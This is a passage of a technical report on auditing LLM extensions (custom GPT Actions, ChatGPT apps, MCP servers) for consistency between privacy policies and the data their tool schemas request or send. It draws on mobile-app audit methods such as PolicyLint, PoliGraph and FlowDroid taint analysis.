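# Disclosed and observed data collection in LLM plugins and custom GPTs, audited with methods from mobile apps

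## How extensions receive user data and what a consistency audit compares

An extension is a third-party add-on that connects an AI assistant such as ChatGPT to data and services that its large language model (LLM) lacks, for example live flight prices, a calendar or a job board. For most tasks, the assistant has to send some information about the user to a server that the extension's developer runs. The developer states in a privacy policy which data it collects. The user sees at most a request for approval before the data is sent.

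For more than a decade, researchers have compared what smartphone app developers disclose in their privacy policies with the data that the apps send. This comparison is called a consistency audit in this report. More recently, researchers have begun to audit LLM extensions in the same way. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that third parties configure with their own instructions, files and tools. The two largest audits of them use data from April and May 2024.

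### A job-search GPT

A developer building a custom GPT for finding jobs might write instructions, upload a few files about CVs and interviews, and add an Action, which is a connection to an outside web service. This example is invented, but each of its parts has a counterpart in real GPTs. In 2024, the Action was the part that mattered for privacy, because a custom GPT could send data to a developer's server only through an Action. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) examined about 119,000 GPTs crawled in May 2024 and found Actions in only 4.6% of them.

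To set up an Action, the developer supplies a tool schema, a specification in a standard format called OpenAPI. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the schema tells ChatGPT which server to call, which endpoints (addresses on that server) exist and which parameters each endpoint accepts. A parameter is one named field, with a description in ordinary language. Simplified, the schema of the job-search GPT might look like this:

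```
operationId: searchJobs
parameters:
  - name: email
    description: Email address to which matching jobs are sent
  - name: phone
    description: Phone number for recruiters to call
  - name: salary
    description: Lowest yearly salary the user will accept
  - name: original_text
    description: The user's full request, word for word
```

The first three fields each name a kind of data, but "original_text" can hold anything the user writes. A developer may want it for harmless reasons, such as matching jobs on details that the other fields leave out, but the developer also receives whatever else the message contains. Wu and colleagues found a real case like this in Healthy Chef, a GPT for recipes and diet plans. Its recipe Action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising Action in the same GPT received the entire query, including health details.

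### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user, Dana, tells the job-search GPT that she lost her bookkeeping job after a back operation and wants part-time work near Leeds for at least £28,000 a year. She gives her email address and asks the GPT to send matches there.

1. **The schema enters the context window.** When Dana opens the GPT, ChatGPT loads its instructions and the Action's schema into the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. The developer's own program stays on the developer's server. All that ChatGPT has of it is the description in the schema.

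2. **The model writes the call.** After reading Dana's message, the model selects the Action as the way to answer it and produces a structured request: the name of the operation and a value for each parameter it can fill. It puts her address into "email" and 28,000 into "salary". She gave no phone number, so "phone" stays empty. Her whole message goes into "original_text", back operation and all.

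3. **The platform sends it.** ChatGPT may first ask Dana to approve the request; whether it does depends, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, on the GPT's setup and the type of action. OpenAI's servers then send the values to the endpoint. Dana's own phone or laptop never contacts the developer.

4. **The reply returns.** The developer's server sends back a list of jobs. ChatGPT adds the list to the context window, and the model writes an answer from it.

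Step 2 has no real equivalent in an ordinary mobile app, where a programmer decides in advance which value goes into each field. In an LLM extension, the model makes that choice in each conversation, guided by a one-line description.

OpenAI states that the builders of GPTs cannot view individual conversations. This can be true even when a field like "original_text" sends each of the user's messages to whoever runs the Action's server.

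ChatGPT apps, the newer format, receive data in much the same way. An app's developer runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI assistant through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, describe how the model emits a tool call, ChatGPT passes it to the app's MCP server, and the result goes back into the chat. Dana would have to open the job-search GPT, or at least bring it into a chat, before its Action could receive anything. She would need to connect an app only once, after which the model could call it in any of her chats whenever the conversation seemed relevant, even if she had not added it to that chat.

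### Disclosed, requested, transmitted and retained data

The word "collect" has several meanings in this field, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Suppose the developer's privacy policy says only this about collection: "We collect your email address and your job preferences." For Dana's one message, the results are then as follows.

| Data | Disclosed in the policy | Requested in the schema | Transmitted in Dana's call | Retained by the developer |
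|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Yes, by name | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Phone number | No | Yes | No | Nothing to retain |
| Lowest acceptable salary | Only as "job preferences" | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Back operation | No | Not by name | Yes, inside "original_text" | Unknown |

*Disclosed data* is what the developer says it collects. Anyone can read this disclosure if the link to the privacy policy works. OpenAI requires a valid privacy policy URL for every public GPT with Actions. Wu and colleagues downloaded a policy for about 94% of the Actions in their crawl, although some of the files were empty.

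*Requested data* is the data listed in the schema. Outsiders could read the schemas for custom GPTs too. Wu and colleagues retrieved each GPT's manifest, the file that describes it, from OpenAI's servers, and the manifest contained the schemas of its Actions. Large audits of GPTs were possible mainly because researchers could study thousands of Actions this way without running any of them.

*Transmitted data* is the data an actual call carries. It can omit something the schema lists, such as Dana's phone number, or include something no one would guess from the schema, such as her operation. Outsiders see very little of this data because the traffic runs from OpenAI's servers to the developer's, where researchers can't record it. They can only talk to a GPT themselves and look at what ChatGPT shows of the call. Wu and colleagues illustrate three such conversations. Nobody outside OpenAI and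 the developer can see the calls that other users trigger.

*Retained data* is what the developer keeps afterwards. The job board might delete Dana's message within seconds of replying, or store it for years alongside her email address. No outsider can tell which, and OpenAI states that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store the data.

When Wu and colleagues write that an Action "collects" a type of data, they generally mean that its schema requests it. They acknowledge that this reading can miss data that appears only when an Action runs. A privacy policy usually describes what the company receives or keeps, so this kind of audit compares that description with what the schema requests. The comparison is still useful because a developer who asks for phone numbers should mention them in the policy, but a mismatch doesn't prove that any phone number was sent.

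### The audit in outline

The mobile version of the audit has three steps. First, the researcher extracts claims from the privacy policy, turning a sentence such as "we share your location with advertisers" into a pair of data type (location) and recipient (advertisers). Second, the researcher lists the app's data flows in the same form, using static or dynamic analysis. In static analysis, the researcher reads the app's code without running it and looks for routes by which data such as the phone's location could reach the network. In dynamic analysis, the researcher runs the app and records the data it sends. Third, the researcher compares the two lists. If the app sends location to an advertising company and no claim in the policy covers this, the disclosure is missing. If the developer has denied sharing location at all, the disclosure is false.

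Wu and colleagues applied this structure to GPTs, using the schema in place of code or traffic. They label the outcome in one of five ways. A disclosure is *clear* if a statement in the policy matches the data exactly and *vague* if it matches only in broader terms; both count as consistent. It is *omitted* if no statement corresponds to the data, *ambiguous* if statements contradict each other, and *incorrect* if the developer has stated the opposite. For the job-search GPT, the email address would be labeled clear, the salary vague and the phone number omitted.

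An audit using Wu and colleagues' method would probably miss the back operation. They count raw user input among search queries, so the audit would most likely classify "original_text" as a search query, and nothing in the schema would mark it as a source of health data. Because the audit examines the schema rather than the conversation, it would also report a missing disclosure for a phone number that Dana never gave.

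If the developer had plainly disclosed all four parameters, including the verbatim copy of every request, the GPT's disclosures would have been fully consistent with its collection, but it would have received the same data. The comparison does not determine whether collection is excessive, such as whether a job search needs a copy of the user's message.

### Extension formats since 2023

OpenAI has changed its extension format several times and has used the word "plugin" for two different things. The first plugins, released in 2023, each linked the conversation to an outside web service. OpenAI opened them to selected users in March of that year and to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in May. Sources disagree on when they closed. The course provider Coursera gives April 2024, while Wang and colleagues mention early 2025 in passing, without a reference. The earlier date is better supported.

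OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 at its first developer event. ITPro's *OpenAI talks a big game with its GPT Store* reports that OpenAI promised there that people could build them in plain language, without coding. Actions replaced the old plugins, but in a manifest that Wu and colleagues reproduce, the Action still has the type label "plugins_prototype".

The total number of GPTs is uncertain. Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, reports that OpenAI cited more than 3 million when it opened its GPT Store in January 2024, while the outside service Originality.ai estimated about 159,000 active GPTs in the store a few weeks later. OpenAI offered no full downloadable list, so Wu and colleagues worked mainly from third-party indexes. Their sample of 119,000 GPTs equals about 75% of the lower figure and about 4% of the higher one.

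ChatGPT apps followed on 6 October 2025. On 17 December, OpenAI opened an app directory and began accepting submissions from developers (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Every submission needs a privacy policy, and when a user connects an app, ChatGPT is supposed to show which types of data the developer may receive. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888, including 32 older ones from OpenAI, by 4 May 2026. In March 2026 alone, 369 apps were added.

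The newest format is again called a plugin, but in 2026 a plugin is a bundle of instructions, reference files and connected apps. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) describes it as spanning both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its instructions take the form of skills, which are installable folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent follows using the access it already has. Unlike an Action or an MCP server, a skill need not have its own endpoint, and an auditor may find no schema in which a developer has listed the data.

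These plugins are to replace custom GPTs, which OpenAI is retiring. The September version of OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* already covered all ChatGPT plans, but its detailed dates were for Enterprise workspaces, the accounts of large organisations. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, reported on 2 December that the FAQ now gives 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for every plan. The two exceptions are workspaces under FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services) and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral. In the autumn, OpenAI's help pages gave 11 February 2027 as the date for both, but Blanco and Januschewsky report that the newer FAQ gives 28 February. The date depends on the workspace where the GPT was created, so how long someone with a free account can keep using a public GPT depends on its creator's workspace.

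New GPTs have mostly stopped appearing. Personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list the same cutoff for affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October.

The migration rules matter more than the dates for anyone using the 2024 audits today. A GPT's instructions become a skill in the new plugin, its files become reference files, and apps already connected to it move across, but custom Actions are not carried over. If the developer of the job-search GPT migrated it, the plugin would keep the advice on CVs but lose the connection to the job board, along with all four parameters. To restore the connection, the developer would have to set up a replacement, such as an app with its own MCP server, and could write a different schema for it.

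## What developers must disclose and how policy text becomes checkable claims

If the developer of the job-search GPT rebuilds its lost connection as an app, OpenAI will require a privacy policy, and data protection law may require one too. Their requirements for the policy differ, which affects how much an auditor can conclude when it doesn't mention phone numbers.

### Legal duties

US federal law does not require every developer to publish a privacy policy, although California and some other states have such rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act does ban deceptive acts and practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regards a statement or an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer who writes "we never collect phone numbers" and then collects them clearly risks violating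 Section 5. If the developer collected phone numbers without ever mentioning them, the FTC would have to argue that the omission misled people.

Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to tell that person, at the time of collection, why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. UK law has kept a nearly identical article.

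Article 13, which covers data collected directly from the person, doesn't require developers to disclose the categories of data, which is awkward for an audit that begins with categories. Article 14 does require this, but it applies when the data comes from somewhere else. The distinction makes sense for a paper form, where people can see what information they are giving. But Dana typed one message to ChatGPT, and a model chose which parts of it to send to the job board. Lawyers could argue that the developer obtained her data from her or that it obtained the data from OpenAI.

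A mismatch between policy and schema is evidence for a legal case, but it doesn't settle one. A regulator would still have to show that the developer received the data and didn't just ask for it, that the user wasn't told in another notice, and, in an FTC case, that the mismatch mattered to consumers. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2019), who studied contradictions within app privacy policies in *PolicyLint*, knew of no case in which a regulator had acted on a self-contradictory policy, though they thought some of their findings could meet the FTC's definition of deception. The law firm Fox Rothschild was more confident, warning in *Study of Android App Privacy Policies Finds Contradicting Language* (2020) that contradictions can reveal deceptive statements on which the FTC and European authorities can act. Several companies corrected their policies after Andow's team contacted them.

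Undisclosed collection is a more serious mismatch than disclosed collection that never happens. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* that the policy linked from an app store often covers a company's website, accounts and apps together. Such a policy may describe collection that the app never carries out, but this doesn't seriously mislead anyone about the app's behaviour. A regulator has stronger grounds to act when an app sends data that even this broad policy omits.

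### OpenAI's rules for Actions and for plugins

OpenAI required a policy link for each Action in a custom GPT but none for the GPT as a whole. Wu and colleagues note that this differs from other platforms, where an app's own policy is supposed to cover the outside services built into it. Healthy Chef, for example, needed a policy for its recipe Action and another for its advertising Action, but none explaining what the GPT as a whole did with a question about someone's diet. The GPT's interface did not list its Actions, so users had no easy way to learn that there were two policies to read.

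OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* for the 2026 plugin directory go further. They apply to every listed plugin, including those that contain only skills, and require a policy to state the categories of personal data collected, the purposes, the categories of recipients, the retention period, and any controls that users have. An auditor can check for these items without observing any data flow; for example, a policy that gives no retention period violates the guidelines.

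The guidelines also limit what a tool may ask for. Developers may not add fields "just in case" or request full conversation histories, raw transcripts or collections of earlier messages. A tool may have a short field for the user's intent if the field clearly improves the result and stays within what the request needs. Tools may never ask for legally protected health information, government identity numbers, payment card data or passwords.

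Under these rules, the job-search developer would probably have to drop "original_text", the field that disclosed Dana's back operation to the job board. A field for "part-time bookkeeping" could replace it. The phone number would be hard to justify unless recruiters call applicants. Even a city field would need some thought, because OpenAI tells developers to avoid raw location fields and get a user's location through a separate, platform-controlled channel.

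None of this shows how plugins behave. OpenAI already prohibited Actions from collecting passwords in 2024, and Wu and colleagues found Actions that requested them anyway. But the newer rules let an auditor compare the schema with OpenAI's limits as well as with the policy. Checking against OpenAI's limits could catch a field that is fully disclosed but excessive, which a consistency audit would pass.

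### From a sentence to a claim

An audit begins by turning the policy's prose into claims. Andow and colleagues built a tool for this, also called PolicyLint, and ran it on the policies of 11,430 Android apps. Suppose the job-search policy says, "We share your email address with recruiters." PolicyLint would process that sentence roughly as follows.

1. **Label the terms.** A language-processing model marks "email address" as data and "we" and "recruiters" as parties. The off-the-shelf model that Andow's team started with found only 8% of such terms in their test sentences. After they retrained it on 500 sentences labelled by hand, it found 82%, and 84% of its labels were correct.

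2. **Find the verb and its grammar.** The program looks for one of 23 verbs of sharing or collecting, such as "disclose", "sell" or "gather". It then checks the structure of the sentence against 82 known patterns.

3. **Write down the full statement.** This has four parts: (we, share, email address, recruiters).

4. **Reduce sharing to collecting.** The statement becomes two claims: (we, collect, email address) and (recruiters, collect, email address).

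In its final form, a policy claim specifies who does or does not collect which type of data. A data flow also consists of a type of data and a recipient, so the claim can be compared with the flow.

Negative sentences need more care. PolicyLint splits "We do not collect personal information except your phone number" into two claims, that the company does not collect personal information and that it does collect phone numbers. It treats a promise not to collect something "without your consent" as a claim that the company collects it, since most people consent.

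One of PolicyLint's conversion rules assumes that a company collects any data it says it does not share. If a policy says "We do not share your phone number with advertisers", PolicyLint infers that the company collects the number and that advertisers do not. Andow and colleagues reason that a company would be unlikely to mention not sharing data it never had. This is plausible, but it means PolicyLint can treat a company as having disclosed its own data collection when the policy only denies sharing the data.

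The claims also omit the purpose of the collection. A company that states "We do not use your location for advertising" may still collect location for maps. *PurPliance* (Bui et al., 2021) added purposes to the extracted statements. In a test of finding contradictions within policies, 95% of the contradictions it reported were real, compared with 19% for an earlier tool, but it found only half of those present.

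### Term hierarchies and PoliGraph

The job-search policy might use the term "contact details" where the schema uses "email". Matching them requires the information that an email address is a kind of contact detail. PolicyLint extracts such relations from the policies themselves, which often define general terms by example. A phrase such as "contact details, including your email address and phone number" places two specific terms under a general one. The program searches thousands of policies for nine patterns of this kind ("such as", "including", "for example" and so on) and joins the results into a hierarchy of data types. It builds a second hierarchy for recipients, in which a particular advertising company comes under "advertisers". If policies differ on which of two terms is broader, the program uses the more common ordering.

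Write *x* ⊑ *y* when *x* means the same as *y* or comes under it. A claim that party *E* collects data *D* then covers a flow of data *d* to recipient *e* when

*d* ⊑ *D* and *e* ⊑ *E*.

"We collect contact details" therefore covers the email address Dana gave, but not her salary or an email address sent to an advertiser.

The same hierarchy reveals contradictions within a policy. One recipe app's policy stated that the company did not collect personally identifiable information, but later said that it might collect the user's email address. The developer apparently did not regard an email address as personal information. Andow and colleagues found logical contradictions of this sort in 14.2% of the policies.

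That share is probably too high. *PoliGraph* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2022) re-examined contradictions reported by earlier tools and judged most of them to be false alarms. For example, a policy may say that the company collects no personal information from children and, elsewhere, that it collects names from its other users. A tool that ignores whose data each sentence is about will wrongly report a contradiction.

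Cui and colleagues also changed the unit of analysis from the sentence to the whole policy. In 135 of 200 policies that they read, the writers had spread statements about the same data over different sections. The travel company KAYAK, for instance, lists location and device information as personal information in one place and says in another that it discloses personal information to travel partners. Read separately, no sentence says that travel partners receive location. PoliGraph stores the policy as a graph, in which the connection is easy to follow:

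```
travel partners       --COLLECT-->  personal information
personal information  --SUBSUME-->  location
personal information  --SUBSUME-->  device information
device information    --SUBSUME-->  IP address
```

A COLLECT edge links a party to a type of data and has purposes attached to it. A SUBSUME edge links a general term to a more specific one. The program can infer from the first two lines that travel partners may collect location.

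PoliGraph keeps the definitions in a policy separate from a general hierarchy based on outside knowledge, such as California's privacy law. The separation matters when a company defines its terms oddly. Many policies use "non-personal information" for data that the law would class as personal, and a tool that relied only on each company's definitions would miss the discrepancy.

### Using an LLM to read the policy

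Wu and colleagues used an LLM instead of grammar patterns to analyze the policies of GPT Actions in three steps. The model first classifies each sentence separately by whether it concerns data collection. It then receives all the selected sentences together, numbered, as context. Finally, it receives the data types that the Action requests, one at a time, and labels each sentence as disclosing that type clearly, vaguely or not at all, or as contradicting its collection. They chose this order because LLMs become less reliable when they process a long document all at once.

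The method has no written hierarchy that an outsider could inspect. Whether "information you provide" covers a job seeker's salary depends on the model's output each time. But the answer includes the number of the sentence it is based on, so a person can check it.

Other teams have used LLMs for part of the work. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro et al., 2026) applied PoliGraph's extraction tool to the policies of GPTs crawled in April 2024, supplemented by an existing dataset. The tool returned 5,741 different phrases for types of data, which an LLM sorted into the team's categories, putting "professional title", for example, under job titles. The LLM was right in about 88% of the 264 cases a researcher checked. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello et al., 2026) used a small open model to list the types of data that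 Android apps' policies report as collected or shared, and compared its lists with human annotations for 100 apps.

Precision and recall measure how well such tools work. Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the items actually present that it finds.

| Method | What it had to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLint, tested by Cui and colleagues | Statements about collection | Not given here | 27% |
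| PoliGraph, grammar-based | Statements about collection | 97% | 66% |
| PoliGraph, LLM version of 2025 | Statements about collection | "High" | 83% |
| Khatun and colleagues | Data types reported as collected | 91% | 93% |
| Khatun and colleagues | Data types reported as shared | 90% | 92% |
| Wu and colleagues | Disclosures inconsistent with the schema | 87% | 99% |

The rows cover different tasks, and only the first three are directly comparable. A tool with 27% recall misses nearly three in four of the collection statements in a policy, so an auditor who relies on it will report many disclosures as absent when they are there. After switching to PoliGraph, Cui and colleagues found that an earlier audit had underestimated how many policies clearly disclose certain sensitive data flows.

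Most errors in Wu and colleagues' method also count against the developer. Two reviewers checked its results for 625 data items from 113 Actions. The method missed almost no real inconsistencies, but about 13% of the inconsistencies it reported were false. A third of the errors concerned user queries. Some policies said the company collects all user input, but the LLM failed to connect this with a parameter for the user's query. The method is therefore weakest on fields like "original_text", which can carry the most data. Another quarter of the errors came from paraphrase, such as when a policy used "sex" and the schema used "gender".

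Language used to be another limit. PoliGraph's tool reads only English, and Carrillo and colleagues had to exclude 232 GPTs whose policies were in other languages. Moran and colleagues machine-translated policies into all 24 official EU languages and asked an LLM which categories of data each policy declares. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. The LLM may have seen the two sets of source policies in training, though others have reported similar scores on new material.

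### App-store labels as ready-made claims

The phone platforms have tried to avoid having to extract claims from policy text by making developers fill in a form. Apple has shown a privacy label for each app in its store since 2020. The label sorts the declared types of data into those used to track the user, those linked to the user's identity and those not linked to it. Google added a Data Safety section to its Play store in 2022. It divides data into 14 categories and 38 more specific types, such as approximate location or purchase history, and developers state which types the app collects and which it shares with third parties.

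Each entry in Google's form is already the kind of claim that PolicyLint has to extract from prose. Interpreting "Shares approximate location" requires no grammatical parsing and no hierarchy beyond Google's own. But developers fill in the form without any systematic check against the app or its policy.

The newest measurements suggest that the labels agree poorly with the policies. Khatun and colleagues compared the two in each of the 14 categories for 6,051 Android apps collected in August and September 2025. The label and the policy disagreed in 33% of the comparisons for collection and 31% of those for sharing, usually because the policy mentioned something that the label left out. Much of the agreement arose because neither document mentioned most of the categories. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and reaches 1 when two sources agree completely, was about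 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

The figures for sharing depend partly on how sharing is defined. Google's definition excludes transfers to companies that process data on the developer's behalf, but a policy may well mention them. Where a policy stated only that the company "may share your information", Khatun and colleagues assumed that it shared every type of data it collected. They tried other assumptions and still found sharing less consistent than collection.

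They also report that more than 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency in the label. Such figures sound worse than they are because one misread category is enough to count an app as inconsistent. If a tool misread one category in twenty, and its errors were independent, about half of all apps would show at least one false mismatch across 14 categories. The comparison by category is therefore more informative.

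Moran and colleagues added a record of what apps transmit. They ran 2,611 Android apps from the Spanish Play store for five minutes each and looked for personal data in the traffic. They then calculated the share of apps with at least one conflict between each pair of sources.

| Comparison | Apps compared | Apps with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic contained data missing from the policy | 2,187 | 22.5% |
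| Traffic contained data missing from the label | 2,441 | 7.7% |
| Policy and label disagreed | 2,047 | 70.8% |

Moran and colleagues advise against concluding that labels are more accurate than policies, because their comparison with labels covers fewer categories of data. Policies most often omitted technical information such as the phone's model, which an app's built-in software components often send automatically, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Among apps from public bodies, 49.5% sent something that their policy left out, compared with 15.1% of popular commercial apps. Both figures are minimums, since a five-minute test with random taps misses whatever an app sends after a login.

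Privacy labels have problems in Apple's store as well as Google's. *Lalaine* (2022) examined non-compliance with Apple's labels at scale. A structured form makes a developer's claim easy to read and compare but does little to ensure that the claim is true.

OpenAI's submission rules for its plugin directory include no such form. Developers must supply a policy in prose and annotate each tool with details such as whether it only reads data or can also change it. The annotations don't cover which personal data the tool receives. The closest thing to a label is the notice of data types that ChatGPT is supposed to show when a user connects an app.

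A tool schema could supply part of a privacy label. It already names the fields, and OpenAI requires each tool's description to match its schema and behaviour. A phone app's label has to summarise code that users can't read, whereas the job-search app's label could start from the schema's "email", "phone" and "salary" fields and add the missing purposes, recipients and retention. Similarly, Wu and colleagues suggest that the LLM that helps people build GPTs could also help them draft an accurate privacy policy. Free-text fields would remain a problem, because no form can list in advance what users will write.

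### The policies behind Actions in 2024

All these methods work only if the link in a schema leads to a policy about the extension, and for many Actions in 2024 it did not. In a May 2024 crawl, Wu and colleagues retrieved a file from this link for 93.96% of 4,592 Actions. One Action whose policy they could not open received chest X-rays from a GPT for checking pneumonia symptoms.

Of the policies Wu and colleagues retrieved, 38.56% appeared for more than one Action. Some repetition is harmless, since a company may use one policy for all its Actions. But when they examined the contents of policies that appeared at least four times, they found that this kind of reuse explained only about a fifth of the cases.

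| Content of the repeated policy | Share |
|---|---|
| Policy of an outside service such as GitHub or Google | 33.5% |
| Nothing | 27.0% |
| One policy for several Actions of the same company | 19.2% |
| Program code that displays a policy in a browser | 17.8% |
| OpenAI's own privacy policy | 5.3% |
| A single invisible pixel for tracking visitors | 3.8% |

The fourth row may reflect how the crawl worked more than what the developers did. Someone who opened the link in a browser would probably have seen a policy, but the researchers' program saved only the code meant to load it. Developers whose links led to empty files or tracking pixels don't have this excuse.

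Many of the remaining policies contained little information. About 12% of Actions had a policy shorter than 500 characters, typically a general assurance that the service collects no personal data or never sells it. A further 5.5% of policies were near-copies of one another, all made with the online generator freeprivacypolicy.com and with little changed except the Action's name.

Carrillo and colleagues found more signs of policy generators in their data from April 2024. They counted 379 links to policies on privacypolicyonline.com and 180 to freeprivacypolicy.com. Because they identified generators by web address, they would have missed generated text that developers had copied to other sites. Another 142 links led to the Canadian government's website, sometimes directly to legislation. They also classified 388 links to google.com and 155 to github.com as other companies' generic policies.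 Some of these could be documents that developers wrote themselves and stored there, but the policy contents that Wu and colleagues examined suggest that borrowing was common.

Wu and colleagues reported available policies for 94% of Actions, counting any Action whose link returned a file, even an empty one. Carrillo and colleagues counted only GPTs with a policy that their tool could compare with the parameters, which gave 3,400 of 5,286, or 64%. The lower figure is the better guide to how many users could have learned anything from the link.

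A borrowed policy can also skew an audit in the developer's favour. In Google's policy, "we" means Google. A program that takes "we" to mean whoever runs the Action will credit a one-person job board with all of Google's disclosures, including email addresses, phone numbers and location. Carrillo and colleagues partly guard against this by counting reliance on a parent organisation's policy as only a partial disclosure. An empty file at least produces the right result, because the program finds no claims and counts every parameter in the schema as undisclosed.

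## Static analysis of code, from Android apps to MCP servers and skills

An auditor can recognise an empty or borrowed policy without examining the software. To check whether a proper policy is accurate, the auditor also needs a list of the software's data flows. If the code is available, the auditor can build that list with taint analysis, which tracks a sensitive value from where the program reads it to where it leaves the program.

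### Taint analysis in five lines

Suppose the job board also offered a phone app, and the app contained these lines:

```
1  place = phone.get_location()
2  job   = screen.read_text("job title")
3  query = job + " near " + place
4  log("search started")
5  send("jobs.example", query)
```

The auditor starts by listing sources and sinks. Sources are operations that return sensitive data, in this case "get_location". Sinks are operations through which data can leave the program, in this case "log" and "send".

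Line 1 calls a source, so the analysis marks "place" as tainted. Line 2 reads a text box, which is not on the list of sources, so "job" remains untainted. Line 3 builds "query" partly from a tainted value, so "query" becomes tainted. Line 4 calls a sink but passes it only a fixed phrase. Line 5 passes "query" to a sink, so the analysis reports a flow of location data to jobs.example.

The auditor can then check whether any claim in the policy covers this flow. If the programmer had left "place" out of line 3, the analysis would report nothing, even though the app would still read the location and contact the server. A cruder check that only looked for both operations would raise a false alarm in that case.

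The result depends heavily on the lists. If the auditor added text boxes to the sources, line 5 would produce a second flow, carrying the job title.

### FlowDroid and Android packages

*FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to whole Android apps. An Android package is a compressed archive, so anyone with the file can unpack it. The tool of the same name reads the compiled code, the manifest that lists the app's components, and the layout files that describe its screens. Its sources and sinks come from a separate project, SuSi, which catalogued the Android system calls that return data such as location or contacts (sources) and those that can pass data on, for instance over the network (sinks).

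Finding the paths between them is harder than in the five-line example because an Android app has no single starting point. Android calls the app's methods when the user opens a screen or presses a button. In one example from Arzt's team, an app reads a password when a screen restarts and sends it by text message when the user presses a button. No code connects the two events, and only a layout file links the button to its method.

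FlowDroid generates an artificial main method for each app, which can call the app's methods in any order that Android might. It builds a call graph from this method, a map of which methods can call which others, and follows tainted values through the graph. It also tracks the parts of an object separately, so that a user name doesn't become tainted just because the program stores it in the same object as a password.

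Arzt and colleagues tested FlowDroid on DroidBench, a set of 39 small apps they wrote for the purpose. FlowDroid found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct. Two commercial tools found 50% and 61% of the leaks.

They then ran FlowDroid on 500 popular apps. Most of the apps, probably by accident, wrote sensitive data such as location or the phone's unique identifier into logs and preference files. The game Hugo Runner, for example, saved the player's coordinates in a file that no other app could read. FlowDroid correctly detected that the data reached a sink, but this flow didn't send it to the developer. An auditor checking a privacy policy would have to ignore such flows and look for sinks that send data to someone.

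### What static analysis gets wrong

Static analysis can only indicate potential violations, as Ziepel, Escher and colleagues (2026) point out in *mopri*. It may report a path through code that never runs, such as a feature that the developer disabled but left in the package. FlowDroid also treats an array as one unit, so if one entry is tainted, it marks the whole array as tainted.

FlowDroid can also miss data flows. Reflection lets a program select a method by name while it is running, and FlowDroid can follow the call only if the name appears as fixed text in the code. It can't read components written in languages such as C, so it relies on general rules about what probably happens to the data there. If an app downloads more code after installation, FlowDroid can't analyze that code because it isn't in the package.

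Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 static tools on 1,000 apps and compared the call graphs with the methods that the apps executed during five minutes of random input. On average, the tools missed 61% of the executed methods, mainly because of implicit calls, in which Android or another framework starts a method that nothing in the app's own code calls. The comparison covers only the methods that the random input reached, which were 8% of the average app's methods.

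An auditor cares more about sources and sinks than about methods in general. In a newer test, *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (Islam and Guan, 2026) found that, for the median app, FlowDroid's call graph contained 41.1% of the source and sink methods recorded at runtime. Another tool, Gator, contained 95.6%, but it produced a graph for only 733 of the 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory on the others. Its graphs were also very large, with a median of about 1.7 million links between methods.

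A method missing from the call graph doesn't always mean a missed leak, and Islam and Guan turned off FlowDroid's taint tracking to measure the graph alone. Still, the contrast with 93% on DroidBench suggests that results on small test apps are a poor guide to performance on commercial ones. When a static audit finds a flow that the policy omits, the auditor has a specific path to check, but an app may still send the data even if the audit finds no flow.

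### WeChat mini-apps

Mini-apps are small programs that run inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, without separate installation. Like GPTs, they depend on a host platform for many of their functions. But a mini-app runs on the user's phone, unlike a GPT's Action, so researchers can download its code.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Do as You Say*, collected about 100,000 mini-app packages, unpacked them and found privacy policies for 2,998. They couldn't reuse FlowDroid without changes, because mini-apps use JavaScript and WeChat's own system calls. They compiled a list of 150 sources from WeChat's manual. XiaoMaQun, a mini-app for sharing chat groups, obtained the user's location through the source "wx.chooseLocation" and sent it to an outside server through the sink "wx.request", but its privacy policy did not mention location.

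They classed 89.4% of the 2,998 mini-apps as inconsistent. This figure is a poor measure of hidden collection because it includes mini-apps whose policies disclosed more than their code collected. The most common undisclosed item, found in 1,980 mini-apps, was "request return", data that a server had sent back to the mini-app, which a user would hardly expect a privacy policy to list.

The change of language also made the analysis somewhat less accurate. In a manual check of 620 flows from seven mini-apps, the analysis had failed to follow 94 all the way through. JavaScript doesn't require programmers to state what kind of value a variable holds, so the tool often couldn't determine whether an operation such as "push" added data to a list or did something else.

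### What changes with an MCP server

In the phone app, the call to "get_location" told the auditor what kind of data to follow. An MCP server needs no such call to obtain the user's data. The data arrives in the parameters that the model has filled in:

```
@mcp.tool
def search_jobs(email, salary):
    log(email)
    return job_board.search(salary)
```

The first line registers the function as a tool the assistant can use. The function then writes the email address to a log, sends the salary to an outside job board, and returns the board's answer to the model.

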